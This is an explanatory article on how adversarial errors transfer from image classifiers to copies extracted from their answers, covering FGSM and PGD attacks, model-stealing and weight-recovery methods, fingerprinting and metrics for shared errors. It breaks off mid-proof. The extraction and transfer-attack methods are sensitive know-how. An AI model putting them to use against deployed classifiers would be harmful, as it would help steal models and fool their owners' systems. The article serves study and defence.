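# How adversarial errors pass from a neural network to copies extracted from it

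## Source models, copies and the measurement of shared errors

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "stop sign". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers (weights) tuned on labelled examples. A second network trained on the first one's answers, instead of the true labels, tends to learn the first network's mistakes as well as its skill. These mistakes occur both on ordinary pictures and on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a given model misclassifies them.

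*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported adversarial examples for every network it covered. A relatively large fraction of them also fooled other networks that had been trained from scratch with different settings or on separate data. Two networks can therefore share errors even if neither was copied from the other. To measure how many errors a copy inherited, researchers must first estimate how many it would share with the source model if it had been trained independently.

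### A small classifier and its boundary

A simple classifier for telling handwritten 7s from 3s takes a picture of 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs "7" if the total, called the score, is positive and "3" if it is negative. Its decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the top class changes, is the set of pictures with a score of zero. A picture's margin is its distance from that boundary. Training lowers the loss, a number that is higher when the output fits the correct label less well. The input gradient gives the direction of change in the input that raises the loss fastest, and the rate at which the loss rises in that direction.

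Suppose that every weight has a size of 0.05, some positive and some negative, and that a picture of a 7 has a score of 4. Moving each pixel by an amount ε, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative, lowers the score by ε × 0.05 × 784, or 39.2ε. The input gradient gives the direction for each pixel. This calculation ignores pixels that are already fully black or white and cannot move further. The score reaches zero at an ε of about 0.10, so the margin, measured as the largest change to any single pixel, is about 0.10. At ε = 0.25 the score is −5.8 and the program classifies the picture as a 3. The direction of the changes matters because random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.35.

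*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) tested a linear classifier that misclassified 1.6% of ordinary 3s and 7s and 99% of those altered with ε = 0.25. In a deep network the boundary curves and the gradient differs from picture to picture, but small changes can still cause errors. In the paper's best-known example, GoogLeNet labelled a panda a gibbon after a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The margin of such a network has no simple formula, but it can be estimated with DeepFool, an algorithm described in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019). DeepFool treats the boundary near the input as straight, steps to it, and repeats until the label changes.

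The experiments on copies repeatedly use three attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), where y is the true label and L the loss. It needs only one gradient calculation, but it does not search for the smallest change that causes an error.

The iterated form, or basic iterative method, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. After each step it clips the image so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε.

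Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same kind of step and each time moves the result back to the nearest point in the allowed set of changes. With a per-pixel limit, this means clipping each pixel's change to that limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from many random points in the allowed set and found that the runs ended at similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

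In these basic forms the attacks are untargeted, meaning they succeed if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for one chosen wrong label. Both kinds need the model's gradients, and so require full knowledge of the model, including its weights. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call this white-box access in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*. Someone who can only send pictures to a commercial service and read the replies does not have this access.

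### Source, copy and independent model

The source model is the original network, and a copy is a model trained on the source's answers to a set of inputs, called the query set. These answers may be hard labels (the top class only) or soft labels (the full list of class probabilities). An independent model learns the same task from true labels, without the source's answers. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) call the copy a surrogate and the independent model a reference model. In their account, the copy is trained to agree with the source and the independent model to agree with the truth, so their training objectives differ wherever the source is wrong.

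Terminology varies between papers, and "source" is especially easy to misread. In work on transferable attacks, it often means the model on which the attacker prepares the adversarial examples, which in a theft would be the copy.

An attacker who lacks access to a service's gradients can train a copy on its replies, compute gradients on the copy, and send the resulting adversarial examples to the original. *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a 2018 overview of the field, compares this with attacking through a model that the attacker has trained on other data. Success with such a model depends partly on luck, whereas an attacker with a copy can raise the transfer rate by working to make the copy match the original's decision boundary more accurately.

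*IrisFP* (2026) describes a way for owners to recognise stolen models. The owner prepares adversarial examples on the protected model, keeps them secret, then sends them to a suspect model and counts how many answers match the recorded ones. The owner treats too many matches as evidence of theft. The stolen models include models trained on the original's answers and edited versions of the original file, which start from its weights. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) also requires uniqueness, meaning that independently trained models should be unlikely to give the recorded answer. Lukas and colleagues call adversarial examples with this selectivity conferrable.

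Shared errors also matter when nobody is stealing a model. Engineers routinely use distillation, which trains one model to match another's outputs, to make a smaller and cheaper model, and they may pass on faults without noticing. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) tested this with a planted error. A small language model learned from text in which "tha" replaced every "the", and a student distilled from it picked up the misspelling more than control models did. Planting the error made its origin clear, but it was a crude error in ordinary text, so the result is only weak evidence about adversarial examples.

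### Two directions of transfer

An experimenter can prepare adversarial examples on the source and test them on the copy, or do the reverse. Transfer from source to copy shows whether the copy fails where the source fails, which both an owner and an engineer who distils a model need to know. Transfer from copy to source shows whether the copy is a good enough stand-in for an attacker to find the source's weak points.

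Adversarial examples may transfer from a source model to its copy at a different rate than from the copy to the source. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples to make it more robust, then exchanged examples between it and the original network. Examples made on the original fooled the more robust network 19.6% of the time, while examples made on the more robust network fooled the original 40.9% of the time. Neither network was a copy of the other, but a copy may also be more or less robust than its source, so the rate measured in one direction can't be assumed to hold in the other.

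*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that they used three measures. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the copy labels correctly, and fidelity is the share on which the copy and source agree. Transferability is the share of adversarial examples made on the copy that also fool the source, so it covers only transfer from the copy to the source. None of the three measures involves an independent model.

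### Four measures

Write f for the source, g for the copy and h for an independent model. On N inputs drawn from some stated distribution, usually an ordinary test set,

fidelity = (number of inputs x with g(x) = f(x)) / N.

For the other measures, take pictures that all three models classify correctly, alter them in an attack on the source, and keep the n altered pictures x′ that succeed, so that f(x′) ≠ y. Then

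transfer rate T(g) = (number of x′ with g(x′) ≠ y) / n,

same-label transfer rate S(g) = (number of x′ with g(x′) = f(x′)) / n,

excess transfer = T(g) − T(h), in percentage points.

The filters exclude pictures that the copy mislabels even when they are unaltered, because these ordinary mistakes would inflate T. They also exclude attacks that failed on the source, because T would otherwise depend on the strength of the attack as well as the similarity of the models.

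The same-label rate, S, is fidelity measured on the successful adversarial examples instead of on ordinary inputs. Lukas and colleagues score a suspect model this way, by how often it agrees with the source's labels on a set of adversarial examples. S can never exceed T, because the source mislabels every successful adversarial example x′, so a copy that gives the same label is also wrong. The difference T − S is the share of examples that both models get wrong but label differently. With only two classes, there is only one wrong label, so S and T are equal.

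A copy that agreed with its source on every possible input would have T = S = 100%. Agreement on a test set does not guarantee this, because test sets contain almost no altered pictures, so these pictures barely affect the average agreement.

In a hypothetical experiment, an attack on a ten-class source model yields 1,000 successful adversarial examples, and the experimenter tests them on a copy of the source and on an independent model.

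| | Copy | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong label as the source | 620 | 310 |
| A different wrong label | 110 | 140 |
| Correct label | 270 | 550 |
| Transfer rate | 73% | 45% |
| Same-label transfer rate | 62% | 31% |

Excess transfer is 73 − 45 = 28 points. The same subtraction on the same-label rates gives 31 points. Suppose that on 10,000 ordinary test pictures, the copy gives the same label as the source on 9,400 and the independent model does so on 9,100. The copy's fidelity is then 94% on ordinary pictures and 62% on the adversarial ones.

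An excess of 28 points does not mean that the copy inherited exactly 280 errors, because the counts do not show which examples fooled which model. If all 450 examples that fooled the independent model also fooled the copy, then 280 examples fooled the copy but not the independent model. With the smallest possible overlap, that number is 550. Finding the actual number requires a record of which models each example fooled.

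### Why a high transfer rate proves little by itself

If the independent model in the example instead erred on 720 of the 1,000 pictures, the copy's transfer rate would still be 73%, but the excess would fall to one point. That is less than the chance error of about two points for samples of this size, so there would be no evidence that training the copy on the source's answers added to its errors.

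Real baselines can be that high. Goodfellow and colleagues took examples that fooled one network and tested them on two models of other types, neither of them a copy. A simple linear model (softmax regression) gave the same wrong label as the network on 54.6% of them, and a radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points, did so on 16.0%. When these models were wrong, they chose the network's wrong label 84.6% and 54.3% of the time, respectively. Dividing each model's first figure by its second gives any-label transfer rates of about 65% and 29%. The researchers also attacked one member of a group of twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds. The group's combined answer, which included the attacked network's, was wrong on 87.9% of the examples.

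These figures date from 2014 and come from simple models, with large perturbations at least in the twelve-network test. In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) report weaker transfer between separately trained networks. They compared 48 ImageNet models and measured how large a change had to be for an example made on one model to fool another. When the first model was picked at random, the attack did worse almost half the time than one that only queries the target. They object to using success rates alone because only large changes fool a robust model, and large changes fool any weaker model, regardless of what the two have in common.

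Perturbation size varies widely across papers on copied models. Oliynyk and colleagues tabulated 12 papers that reported transferability and found maximum changes from 0.01 to 0.90. They warn that the choice of size may affect the transferability score more than the copying method does. A baseline from one paper therefore can't be used to judge a copy in another, and researchers must test the independent model on the same examples as the copy, at the same perturbation size.

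An ownership test with a poor baseline can classify a model as stolen when it is not. *Holmes* (2025) applied dataset inference, an existing test for stolen models, to three networks, A, B and C, each fine-tuned on different data and none derived from another. The test classified A as stolen from B, and both B and C as stolen from A.

Even with a well-matched control, a copy might fail more often than an independent model because it is more fragile in general, regardless of who made the adversarial examples. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) examined this possibility using a teacher, a distilled student and an independent student. Images designed to fool the teacher fooled the distilled student more often than the independent one. Distillation had not made the student more vulnerable to attacks in general, and the paper attributes the increase to inheritance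 from the teacher. In the invented example, the experimenter could check for general fragility by making a second batch of adversarial examples on an unrelated network and seeing whether the copy and the independent model fail on it about equally often.

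## What training on a model's answers fixes and what it leaves open

To make a copy, someone chooses a query set x₁, …, x_N, sends each input to the source f and records the answers. They then adjust the weights of the copy g to lower its average loss against those answers:

L(g) = (1/N) Σᵢ H(f(xᵢ), g(xᵢ)).

Here H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ, summed over the classes k. With soft labels, the loss is lowest when the copy's probabilities equal the source's at every query. With a hard label, p is 1 for the source's top class and 0 for the rest, so the loss falls as the copy gives that class more probability. The loss doesn't use the true label, even where the source is wrong.

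Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, carried out this procedure on an image classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They sent it images from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes, and trained two standard networks on its answers. For an independent comparison, they trained the same networks on ImageNet's own labels. With all 1.3 million images, the larger network's top-five agreement with the source was 96.2% on test images when trained on the source's answers and 95.1% when trained on the true labels. Most of the agreement therefore came from learning the same task, and training on the answers removed a little under a quarter of the remaining disagreement.

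### Between the queries

The loss uses the copy's outputs only at the N queries, so two copies with the same outputs there have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Between the queries, the copy's behaviour depends on the original model's answers to nearby queries and on the copy's architecture, starting weights and training algorithm.

Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2020) point out in *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers* that a source model's answers never contradict each other, so a copy with enough capacity can match every recorded label. Its remaining errors are on inputs outside the query set, and in theory they shrink towards zero as the number of queries grows. But this holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the queries. If the queries resemble the source's training data, and few of those data lie near the decision boundary, the copy may behave quite differently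 from the source near that boundary.

The linear classifier of 3s and 7s from the previous section shows the gap. It has 784 weights and a constant. Suppose the source returns its raw score and the copy is also linear. Each query then gives one linear equation in 785 unknowns, and 785 independent equations would determine the copy completely. Ordinary digits may never supply that many, because some pixels near the corners are black, with a brightness of 0, in every picture. The source always multiplies the weights of those pixels by 0, so its answers don't depend on them, and the copy's weights there can take any value.

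If there are 100 such pixels, each with a weight of −0.05 in the source and 0 in the copy, and all the other weights match, the two models give identical scores on every ordinary digit. An attacker takes a 7 with a score of 1 and brightens the 100 corner pixels by 0.25 each. The source's score falls by 100 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25, to −0.25, and its answer changes to "3". The copy's score stays at 1, so it still answers "7". This adversarial example does not transfer to the copy, although the copy has 100% fidelity on ordinary digits.

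In deep networks, the training method settles much of what the source's answers leave open. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using only 250 of its answers. Ordinary training produced a copy that agreed with the source on 53.6% of test images. A method called MixMatch, which also trains the copy on guessed labels for images that the attacker never sends to the source, raised this to 88.8%. Both copies used the same number of answers, so the extra 35 points came from the unlabelled images and how MixMatch used them. There is no obvious reason why training on guessed labels for ordinary photographs would also make the copy react to adversarial ones as the source does.

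Theoretical results are similar. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) defines a distilled model's error as the probability that it disagrees with the source on an input drawn from a distribution D. It assumes access to the source's weights as well as sample inputs. If the new type of model can match the source arbitrarily well, and both types form countable classes, then on the order of log(1/δ)/ε samples are enough to bring the error below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For an error of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 300 samples, times a constant. The theorem does not supply a fast algorithm for finding the model. If D is a distribution of ordinary photographs, the distilled model could also disagree with the source on every adversarial example and still keep its error below 1%.

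An attacker with access to the source's gradients can also constrain the copy's behavior around each query. Jagielski and colleagues describe gradient matching, which adds a penalty to the loss for the squared difference between the input gradients of source and copy. In preliminary experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, it raised fidelity from 95% to 96.5%. Their attackers otherwise lacked access to these gradients.

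### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three aims in copying a model. Someone who wants a working classifier without paying to develop one needs task accuracy. Someone who wants to study the source needs fidelity, which is agreement with the source over a chosen distribution of inputs. For preparing adversarial examples, the relevant distribution is one of altered inputs. Functional equivalence is the limiting case, in which g(x) = f(x) for every possible input, including noise and images that no one would photograph.

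Even a functionally equivalent copy can have different weights from the original. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and constant term, and halving its outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so an attacker who has only the answers cannot tell the two versions apart.

Accuracy and fidelity conflict wherever the source errs, because a copy can't match both the truth and the source. If the source is right on 90 of 100 pictures, a copy with perfect fidelity repeats all ten mistakes, while a copy with perfect accuracy agrees with the source on only 90. A thief would prefer a copy without the mistakes, but an attacker preparing adversarial examples would prefer one that keeps them. Together, a copy's accuracy and fidelity also limit how many ordinary errors it can share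 with the source.

### Repeated extractions from the same answers

Jagielski and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST to test whether training on the same answers always produces the same model. They labelled a set of images with the source's answers and trained ten copies on it in each condition. They controlled two kinds of randomness, the starting weights and the order of the training images, each of which is determined by a number called a seed. In one condition both seeds were the same as the source's, so the only remaining randomness came from the graphics processor, whose rounding errors can vary from run to run.

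Agreement was measured on ordinary test images, on images altered by running FGSM on the source (ε = 25/255, about 0.10), and on uniform noise.

| Inputs | Both seeds fixed | Only image order fixed | Only starting weights fixed | No seed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| FGSM images | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Uniform noise | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

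Fixing the seeds hardly changed agreement on test images. On the FGSM images, agreement was 26 points lower than on test images when no seed was fixed and 20 points lower when both were. The table gives no measure of spread, but fixing only one seed gave slightly lower agreement than fixing none, which suggests that differences of a point or two are due to chance.

It is unclear whether the percentages measure agreement among the ten copies, as the paper's text describes, or agreement with the source, as the table's caption implies by calling them extraction fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with the source's exact training set could not exceed a fidelity of about 93.4%. That conclusion follows only if the figures measure agreement with the source. When two copies disagree on an input, at most one of them can match the source, so two copies that disagree on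 a share d of the inputs have an average fidelity of at most 1 − d/2. If the figures measure agreement among copies, the 93.4% on test images therefore allows an average fidelity of up to 96.7%, and the 67.1% on FGSM images allows up to 83.6%.

When both seeds are fixed, the disagreement in the two readings also has different causes. Copies disagree with each other only because of the graphics processor's randomness. A copy can also disagree with its source because the source learned from true labels and the copy learned from the source's answers.

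Under either reading, 67.1% is not a transfer rate. Jagielski and colleagues apparently kept all the FGSM images, including those that the source still classified correctly. Copies probably agree more often on such images, which tend to lie further from the boundary, so agreement on the successful adversarial examples alone may have been lower. The experiment also had no independent model, so it cannot show how much of the agreement came from the source's answers. It does show that copies trained on the same answers can still disagree a good deal, and that they disagree more often on altered images than on ordinary ones.

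The freedom also varied among ordinary images. Jagielski and colleagues ranked the test images in several ways by how typical they were of their class. Under the two best-performing rankings, nearly all of the 90 models trained for the experiment agreed on the labels of the more typical half, so the disagreements were concentrated among the unusual images. More data may reduce the variation. Boix-Adserà cites two earlier studies of distillation, which found that repeated trials with fresh samples consistently produced the same model only when they used a significant amount of data.

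### Rebuilding the weights

Training is not the only way to make a copy. For some small networks, an attacker can calculate the weights from the answers. Jagielski and colleagues did this for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which they call two-layer networks because the output layer also has weights. The network's output is

f(x) = A₁ ReLU(A₀x + b₀) + b₁,

where A₀ and A₁ hold the weights of the two layers and b₀ and b₁ the constants. The attacker sees the logits, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities.

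Such a network is piecewise linear. As the input moves along a straight line, each logit follows a series of straight segments, with a kink wherever a hidden unit switches on or off. The attacker finds a kink by measuring the logit's slope at both ends of a stretch of the line, calculating where the two segments would meet if extended, and querying that point. If the logit there has the predicted value, the stretch contains exactly one kink. If not, the attacker divides the stretch and tries again.

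Only one unit switches at a kink, so the attacker can work out that unit's weights from the change in slope. Suppose a unit has weights of 2 and −6 on two pixels and an outgoing weight of 0.5. Crossing the kink along the first pixel changes the slope by 0.5 × 2 = 1 in size, and crossing it along the second changes the slope by 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the second weight is three times the size of the first. To compare their signs, the attacker changes both pixels together. The slope then changes by 3 − 1 = 2 rather than 3 + 1 = 4, so the weights have opposite signs.

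This gives all the weights into the unit up to a common factor. The outgoing weight can compensate for the factor's size but not its sign, because a ReLU unit treats positive and negative inputs differently. To find the sign, the attacker constructs inputs that move this unit's value up or down while holding the others at zero, and checks which of them changes the output. Once the hidden layer is known, the attacker can find the output layer by solving a system of linear equations.

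The copies matched the source's label on all 10,000 test images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, when the source had up to 50,000 parameters. With 100,000 parameters, they matched on 99.98%. Copying the smallest networks took about 150,000 queries, and copying the largest took about 1.2 million. Small numerical errors do more damage as the number of weights grows. Jagielski and colleagues therefore also tried a hybrid method, which keeps the calculated hidden weights and uses training to correct the constants and the output layer. Its fidelity was 99.31% on networks with 400,000 parameters.

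They then attacked copies made with the hybrid method, using 20 steps of PGD with a per-pixel limit of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. The transfer rate to the source was 100% for every copy.

All adversarial examples made on a functionally equivalent copy must transfer to the original. The largest copies' test fidelity shows that they were not quite equivalent, yet all their adversarial examples transferred too. A likely reason is that PGD keeps raising the loss after the label changes, which moves the image far enough past the boundary that a slight error in the boundary's position makes no difference. The experiment did not include an independent model. Some of the examples would presumably have fooled one, so the excess transfer could be anywhere below 100 points.

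The method assumes a single hidden layer with fewer units than the input has pixels, logits in 64-bit precision, and an attacker who can send any input. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if the service rounds or perturbs its scores or returns only the label.

Some networks resist any method based on queries. Jagielski and colleagues describe small networks that output zero unless k of the input's pixels each fall within a set range. If each pixel can take 256 values, finding such an input can take about 256ᵏ queries, or nearly 17 million for k = 3. Until then, the attacker cannot distinguish the network from one that always outputs zero. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general, even when both sets of weights are known, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Researchers therefore usually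 report how often the copy and the original agree on a sample of inputs.

### How far weight recovery has come

Cryptographers took up the problem in 2020, when Carlini and colleagues extended the calculation to networks with several hidden layers. They treated it like an attack on a cipher and worked through the network layer by layer. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method and its successors stopped working in practice after about the third layer. In a well-known 2024 result on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units, the attacker was assumed to know the size of every weight already and recovered only the signs.

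*Navigating the Deep* reports complete recovery of networks with eight hidden layers, but each layer had only eight units. Calculated from the stated layer sizes, these networks have about 6,800 parameters for MNIST and 25,000 for CIFAR-10. The copies' relative error was at most 0.00036 on 73% of the input space. The attacker still needed raw 64-bit outputs, knowledge of the architecture and permission to send any input.

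Later work has weakened two of these requirements. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, infer the number and width of the layers while recovering the weights. To do this, they guess a width and check whether the recovered weights show the patterns that a correct guess produces. Their method is for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, do something similar for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image and are common in image recognition.

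The other requirement is access to raw scores. With only hard labels, the attacker has to work from the decision boundary. In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of flat pieces and bends where a hidden unit switches on or off. The directions of the pieces on either side of a bend carry information about that unit's weights. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, collected many such bends and rebuilt networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They believe this is the first complete recovery of trained deep networks from labels alone. The copies agreed with their sources on more than 98% of 100,000 random noise inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Jagielski and colleagues found that trained copies agreed with their sources much less often on noise, though the networks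 and the type of noise were different. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) covers label-only experiments on small fully connected networks and on the small convolutional network LeNet-5.

These attacks are still far from working on the models that companies sell access to. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) states that the efficient query-based attacks are limited to small or simple networks, which usually compute in 64-bit precision, and can't be used on the larger 16-bit convolutional models it studies. Anyone with only query access to a classifier the size of the one trained on Instagram pictures therefore still has to train a copy, even though training doesn't fully determine the result.

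### Many copies with nearly the same fidelity

In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) tried to measure that freedom. They trained one source model for each of seven tasks: three predictions from census data, three kinds of medical image, and the sentiment of financial texts. They copied each source twice, using a different standard extraction method each time. Each copy had the same architecture as its source, which favours a close match.

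They generated variants of each copy with dropout rather than by retraining it many times. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units or weights. They used ten dropout rates from 1% to 10% and drew 5,000 variants at each rate, or 500 for the text model. They calculated fidelity to the source and two measures of disagreement with a reference model h₀. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one variant disagrees with h₀. Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any single variant disagrees with h₀.

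| Task | Dropout rates | Fidelity to source | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 1–10% | about 96% | 30–74% | below 4.4% |
| Employment | 1–3% | about 95% | 28–65% | 3.8–5% |
| Income | 1–3% | mostly above 85% | 20–74% | 8–10% |
| Moved house in the past year | 1–3% | above 94% | 40–100% | close to 0 |

The text model had a fidelity of 92% to 94%, but with one extraction method its ambiguity rose from about 14% at the lowest dropout rate to 87% at the highest. Baltz and colleagues conclude that high fidelity does not make a stolen model interchangeable with the original. They also found that variants with similar fidelity could treat demographic groups differently, most clearly on the income and employment tasks.

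Ambiguity counts an input if even one of 5,000 variants changes its label, so it grows with the number of variants and the figures look more dramatic than they are. If each variant independently had a 0.1% chance of changing each input's label, the expected ambiguity would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. With 500 variants it would be 39%. The last task in the table can therefore have an ambiguity of up to 100% even though no variant disagrees with the reference on more than a tiny share of inputs. Discrepancy is more useful to someone who has a single copy. On the X-rays, no variant disagreed with the reference on more than about one image in 23.

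Dropout is also an imperfect substitute for making new copies. All the variants for a given task and method are altered versions of one trained network, so they include only networks close to it. Training again from other starting weights could produce a quite different copy, so Baltz and colleagues call their estimate conservative. The estimate could also err in the other direction, because an attacker would normally use a copy with all its units switched on, and some of the variants may be damaged networks that no extraction would produce. On the income task, fidelity fell visibly as the dropout rate rose. The Fashion-MNIST experiment is better in this respect because it used retrained copies, though it had only ten in each condition.

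Baltz and colleagues did not measure adversarial transfer and list it among the open questions. Their results support the general point that copies with high fidelity on test inputs can still behave differently, but they do not show how much the transfer rate would vary between copies. Two variants might disagree on X-rays almost on the boundary and still both fail on an adversarial example well past it. Or a copy might, like the linear copy with the wrong corner weights, match the source on every X-ray in the test set but respond differently to a change in pixels that the queries never varied. Measuring the variation would require training several copies from the same answers, with different seeds, and testing the same adversarial examples on each.

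## Ordinary mistakes that a copy repeats

Suppose a source model and its copy both classify an unaltered photograph labelled "cat" as "dog". The cat may be half hidden, or the label may be wrong and the animal really a dog, in which case every good classifier will appear to err. Alternatively, both models may have learned from the same photographs. If nearly every animal on a lead in those photographs was a dog, both might classify a cat on a lead as a dog. Or the copy may have learned the mistake from the source's answers, because the query set contained this picture or similar ones that the source also classified as "dog".

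An independent model trained on the same data as the source can make some of the same mistakes because of hard pictures or misleading patterns, but not because of the source's answers, which it wasn't trained on.

### What accuracy and fidelity reveal

Papers on copying often report the source's accuracy a, the copy's accuracy b and the fidelity F, but not d, the fraction of inputs to which both models give the same wrong label. The three reported figures still set limits on d.

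Let p be the share of inputs that both models label correctly. They agree when both are right or when both give the same wrong label, so F = p + d. Since p can't exceed either model's accuracy,

d ≥ F − min(a, b).

For the upper limit, note that only the source is right on a share a − p of the inputs, and only the copy is right on b − p. On the remaining inputs, both models are wrong but give different labels. That share is 1 − p − d − (a − p) − (b − p), which simplifies to 1 − a − b + p − d. Replacing p with F − d gives 1 + F − a − b − 2d. A share can't be negative, so

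d ≤ (F − a − b + 1)/2.

Jagielski and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that misclassified 4.25% of test images. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures with these formulas.

| Training of the copy | Queries | Accuracy | Fidelity | Same wrong label, % of test images | Same wrong label, % of source's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,000 | 86.51% | 87.37% | 0.86–2.56 | 20–60 |
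| MixMatch | 250 | 87.98% | 88.79% | 0.81–2.53 | 19–60 |
| MixMatch | 1,000 | 90.63% | 91.39% | 0.76–2.51 | 18–59 |
| MixMatch | 4,000 | 93.29% | 93.99% | 0.70–2.48 | 16–58 |

The limits are approximate because the published figures summarise five training runs and several saved versions of each copy. Even so, they show that fidelity is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Fidelity rises by 6.6 points between the first row and the last, but the range for shared mistakes barely changes. At least five of those points must come from additional correct answers.

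The range in the last row is wide because different patterns of error fit the same three figures. On 10,000 test images, the source makes 425 mistakes and the copy makes 671. At one extreme, the copy could mislabel all 425 images that the source gets wrong but give the same wrong label on only 70. At the other, it could give the same wrong label on 247 of them, a different wrong label on one, and the correct label on the remaining 177.

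### Mistakes shared without copying

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, measured how often separately trained networks disagree. For each dataset, they trained the same architecture ten times on the same true labels, varying the starting weights, image order and random changes to the training images. Their CIFAR-10 networks averaged 93.97% accuracy. When one network mislabelled a test image, another gave a different answer 53.8% of the time and repeated the wrong label the other 46%.

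That 46% is well inside the 16% to 58% range for the MixMatch copy, so that copy's published accuracy and fidelity are no evidence that it inherited any mistakes. The figures can't simply be subtracted, because the two experiments used different architectures, but they show how large the baseline can be.

The baseline also depends on the task. The same calculation gives about 30% for SVHN (photographed house numbers), 31% for CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and 55% for ImageNet. ImageNet has 999 wrong labels for each picture, so two networks choosing among them at random would almost never pick the same one. The pictures and the training data evidently push separate networks towards particular mistakes. All the networks for a dataset learned from the same images, so the experiment can't separate the overlap caused by hard pictures from the overlap caused by misleading patterns in the data.

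Error consistency summarises this overlap in a single number. It is Cohen's kappa, an old measure of agreement between two judges, applied to whether each model is right or wrong. Geirhos and colleagues proposed this use of it in 2020. Let c be the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. If their errors fell independently of each other, the expected value of c would be

e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b),

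and error consistency is

κ = (c − e)/(1 − e).

A value of 1 means the models err on exactly the same inputs, and 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance would produce given their accuracies.

Each of the CIFAR-10 networks makes about 603 mistakes on 10,000 test images. When one network is right, another disagrees with it 2.62% of the time, or on about 246 images. On average, the first is wrong and the second right equally often, so both are wrong on about 603 − 246 = 357 images. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 36. The networks are both right or both wrong on 95.1% of the images, compared with the 88.7% expected by chance, so κ = (0.951 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or about 0.57.

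Error consistency does not depend on which wrong label each model gives, so a copy can score higher while repeating fewer of the source's wrong labels. In the extreme case where the MixMatch copy repeats only 70 of them, κ is 0.76, because the copy errs on every image that the source gets wrong. In the case where it repeats 247, κ is 0.42. A researcher who wants to know whether a copy learned particular wrong answers should therefore compare the labels as well.

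### Recognising a copy by its mistakes

If copies repeat more of the source's mistakes than other models do, an owner can use those mistakes to recognise a stolen model. In *Queries, Representation & Detection*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) tested this with a deliberately simple method. The owner sends the suspect model an ordinary input that the source misclassifies, and flags the suspect as stolen if it gives the same wrong label. They call this the Anna Karenina heuristic, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike but unhappy ones differ. Good models likewise give much the same correct answers but differ in their mistakes.

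An exact duplicate of the source always fails this test, because it repeats every wrong answer. For any other suspect, Godinot and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that one query clears it. Let the source have accuracy a, the suspect accuracy b, and let them agree on a share F of inputs. The proof takes four steps:

1. The models disagree on a share 1 − F of all inputs. On some of these the source is right, and on the others it is wrong.
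2. Wherever the source is right and the suspect disagrees, the suspect must be wrong. Such inputs make up at most 1 − b, the suspect's total error.
3. The disagreements on inputs that the source gets wrong therefore make up at least (1 − F) − (1 − b) = b − F of all inputs.
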